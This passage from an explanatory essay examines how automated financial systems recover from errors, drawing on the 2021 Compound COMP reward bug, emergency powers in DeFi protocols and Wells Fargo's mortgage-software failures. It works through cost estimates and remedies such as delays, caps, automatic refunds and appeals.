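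The fault was public within hours. That evening, The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported a statement from Compound Labs, the company that developed the protocol, that deposits were safe.

But nobody could switch the payments off immediately. Every change had to go through a review, a vote and a compulsory waiting period called a timelock, which together took at least seven days, according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021).

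Within hours of the discovery, a community member proposed temporarily disabling all COMP rewards. Most votes were in favour, but the proposer cancelled the plan on 6 October because it would have broken other services that relied on collecting COMP. A narrower fix took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update.

| What happened to the excess COMP | Tokens | Value at about $300 each |
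|---|---|---|
| Users claimed it and returned it | 163,000 | $49 million |
| Users claimed it and had not returned it by mid-October | About 200,000 | $60 million |
| Nobody claimed it | 130,000 | $39 million |

A bank that pays too much into a customer's account can often reverse the entry. Compound recovered about 45% of the claimed tokens, and only because people chose to return them. A later proposal would have recorded how much each user owed Compound, but would not have provided a way to collect the debt. All holders of COMP shared the loss because the extra tokens diluted their own.

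Compound was as open to audit as a financial system can be, because anyone could inspect its code and payments. People found the fault almost at once, but the losses continued because nobody could act on it quickly. The closed lending design described earlier avoids this weakness because managers can still stop the whole system.

### Why users did without an administrator

According to Blockworks, Compound's delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code and to remove Compound Labs from its central role in decisions. An administrator who can replace the code immediately could steal the deposits, and so could a thief who obtained the administrator's password or key.

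If an all-powerful administrator created a 0.1% chance each year of losing all $18.5 billion of deposits, the expected loss would be $18.5 million a year. If having no administrator led once in ten years to a fault as costly as the one in 2021, when $60 million of tokens were not returned, the expected loss would be $6 million a year. With these invented odds, users would be right to prefer the delay. But they would have much less reason to reject someone who could only pause COMP rewards, because that person could not touch the deposits.

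Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, put this choice in a formula. For a single kind of incident, the expected cost of an emergency power is

standing cost + chance of an incident × (time to contain it × damage per hour + disruption)

The power to intervene reduces trust even if nobody ever uses it. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents and studied 52 interventions in detail. A small group holding the keys typically contained a problem in about 30 minutes and a delegated committee in 60 to 90 minutes, while a vote took days or weeks.

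They concede that protocol designers can't estimate the standing cost with much confidence. They also chose the 52 cases for the quality of their records, and the groups often handled different kinds of incident, so the times are only a rough guide.

Some protocols already had emergency powers in 2021. Tally, a newsletter on protocol governance, noted that year that Compound's competitor Aave could bypass its normal voting process in an emergency. It also described a possible compromise, a fast-track vote with a shorter delay but a higher approval threshold.

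Newer arrangements usually give a committee limited powers. Aave's guardians can pause one market or the whole protocol. Curve, an exchange, has an emergency committee that can stop the issue of new reward tokens but can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. A similar power would have suited Compound, because a committee could have stopped the excess payments without being able to decide how much a particular user received.

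Balancer, another exchange, set its power to pause some pools of funds to expire after a fixed period, so that users could eventually trust that nobody would interfere. When attackers exploited a fault in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools but could no longer pause the older ones. Elem and Talmon recommend that such powers expire only after the code has passed specific security checks. With a fixed date, the power can expire while serious faults remain undiscovered.

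### Estimating the harm that remains

A bank can roughly estimate how much harm an error would leave after the bank has corrected it. Write N for the number of decisions a day, e for the share that are wrong, L for the loss from each error, D for the days until the bank corrects the fault, and r for the share of the loss that it can later make good. The remaining harm is

N × e × L × D × (1 − r)

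The table uses invented figures for two kinds of decision.

| | Monthly account fee | Refusal to ease a mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 50,000 | 20 |
| Share that are wrong | 0.1% | 1% |
| Loss from each error | £12 | £100,000 |
| Days until correction | 90 | 90 |
| Total loss | £54,000 | £1,800,000 |
| Share later made good | 98% | 40% |
| Remaining harm | £1,080 | £1,080,000 |

The fee error affects 4,500 customers and the mortgage error only 18 families, but the mortgage error leaves 1,000 times as much harm. If the bank took 1,600 days to correct each fault, roughly the time between Wells Fargo's first discovery and its second, the remaining harm would be £19,200 for the fees and £19.2 million for the mortgages. Both figures would probably be higher in practice, because the share of harm a bank can repair tends to fall as customers move or die.

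Each day's wrong fees leave £12 of lasting harm, while checking all 50,000 decisions in advance would cost the bank £500 even at a penny each. Correcting wrong fees later is therefore the better choice.

Each day's wrong mortgage refusals leave £12,000 of lasting harm. Reviewing all 20 of the day's refusals at £60 each would cost £1,200, so the reviews would prevent more harm than they cost if they caught more than a tenth of the errors and created no new ones. But a reviewer who accepted the software's figures would not catch an error like the one at Wells Fargo.

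### Finding the error before the harm is permanent

The estimate treats every loss as immediate, but a family refused a modification doesn't lose its home that day. Suppose the bank sells the house M days after the refusal. If the bank corrects the fault after D days, only families it refused more than M days earlier have lost their homes:

homes lost = N × e × (D − M), or none if D is less than M

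The example bank wrongly refuses one family every five days. If it sells each house 120 days after the refusal and corrects the fault after 90 days, no family loses its home, provided it also halts the pending sales and reconsiders those refusals. If the correction takes 1,600 days, 296 families lose their homes.

An audit therefore only has to be faster than the harm. A monthly audit may be quick enough for foreclosures, but even an hourly one would be too slow for a faulty trading system like Knight Capital's.

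When an audit comes too late to prevent a loss, correcting the harm afterwards is enough only if money can make up for the loss, the bank can find the people affected, and someone has the funds to pay them. The three failures differ on each of these points.

| | Wells Fargo's fee waivers | Wells Fargo's mortgage software | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time until corrected** | Up to eight years | About eight years | Nine days |
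| **Can money repair the loss?** | Mostly | Only in part, if the family has lost its home | Yes |
| **Can anyone find those affected?** | Yes, from account records | Most, after several attempts | Yes, but they include every holder of COMP |
| **Is there money to pay them?** | Yes | Yes | Only what users chose to return |

### Remedies that keep decisions closed

A bank can reduce lasting harm without letting staff change individual outcomes. One way is to delay a step it can't undo, such as selling a house, until a second program, written independently, has repeated the calculation. If the two results differed, the bank would hold the sale until staff had found the fault and the corrected software had made the decision again.

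A delay costs money, so it should be short. Suppose each mortgage is £200,000 at 5% interest and the bank loses the interest while it waits. A two-week delay for 20 borrowers a day would cost about £7,700 and could prevent up to £20,000 of losses, so it is worthwhile if the second program catches at least about 40% of the errors. A 60-day delay would cost about £32,900, more than it could save. Where a sale already takes months, the bank can run the check in that time at almost no extra cost.

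A cap can also limit the damage, as with the spending limits on AI agents. Suppose a protocol normally pays 2,500 reward tokens a day and its code caps the daily total at 5,000. It could pay out at most 45,000 tokens in nine days, whereas Compound's users claimed roughly 363,000 excess tokens. Honest users might have to wait for some of their rewards but would still receive them. A lender could similarly limit how many foreclosures rely on a new software version until an auditor has checked it.

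Banks can also start with a less drastic action. Until October 2016, Wells Fargo typically froze all of a customer's accounts when it suspected that a deposit was fraudulent, and the freezes lasted at least two weeks on average. It relied largely on software that flagged accounts for employees to review, so having a person in the process did not prevent the harm. The bank is paying more than $160 million to over a million customers. The CFPB now requires it to use a narrower restriction, such as a hold on the suspicious deposit alone, when that is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. If a customer with £2,000 in her account pays in a doubtful £300 cheque, she can still pay her rent from the £2,000 if the bank holds only the cheque.

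Once a bank has found an error, it should pay the people affected automatically, because many won't know they have a claim. In the first Wells Fargo settlement, borrowers received cheques without applying, and by June 2021 they had cashed cheques worth 94% of the money. In the second, borrowers had to submit a form to apply to the separate fund for severe emotional distress, and only 104 of 740 did. Many of the others may not have suffered such distress, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

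The refund process needs checking too. In the second settlement, the company handling the payments put notices in envelopes addressed to the wrong borrowers and had to send them again.

European and British law already require appeals for many automated decisions. Appeals can also reveal faults in the software if the refusal notice lists the main figures used in the decision. If a borrower's notice showed legal fees of $3,500 and the lender's lawyer had charged $2,000, she could point out the difference. Complaints from the public helped the CFPB detect some of the illegal activity at Wells Fargo.

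The bank should record which figure was wrong in each successful appeal. If two appeals in a month succeeded because the same figure was wrong, it could rerun every refusal that used that figure, including those of borrowers who never appealed.
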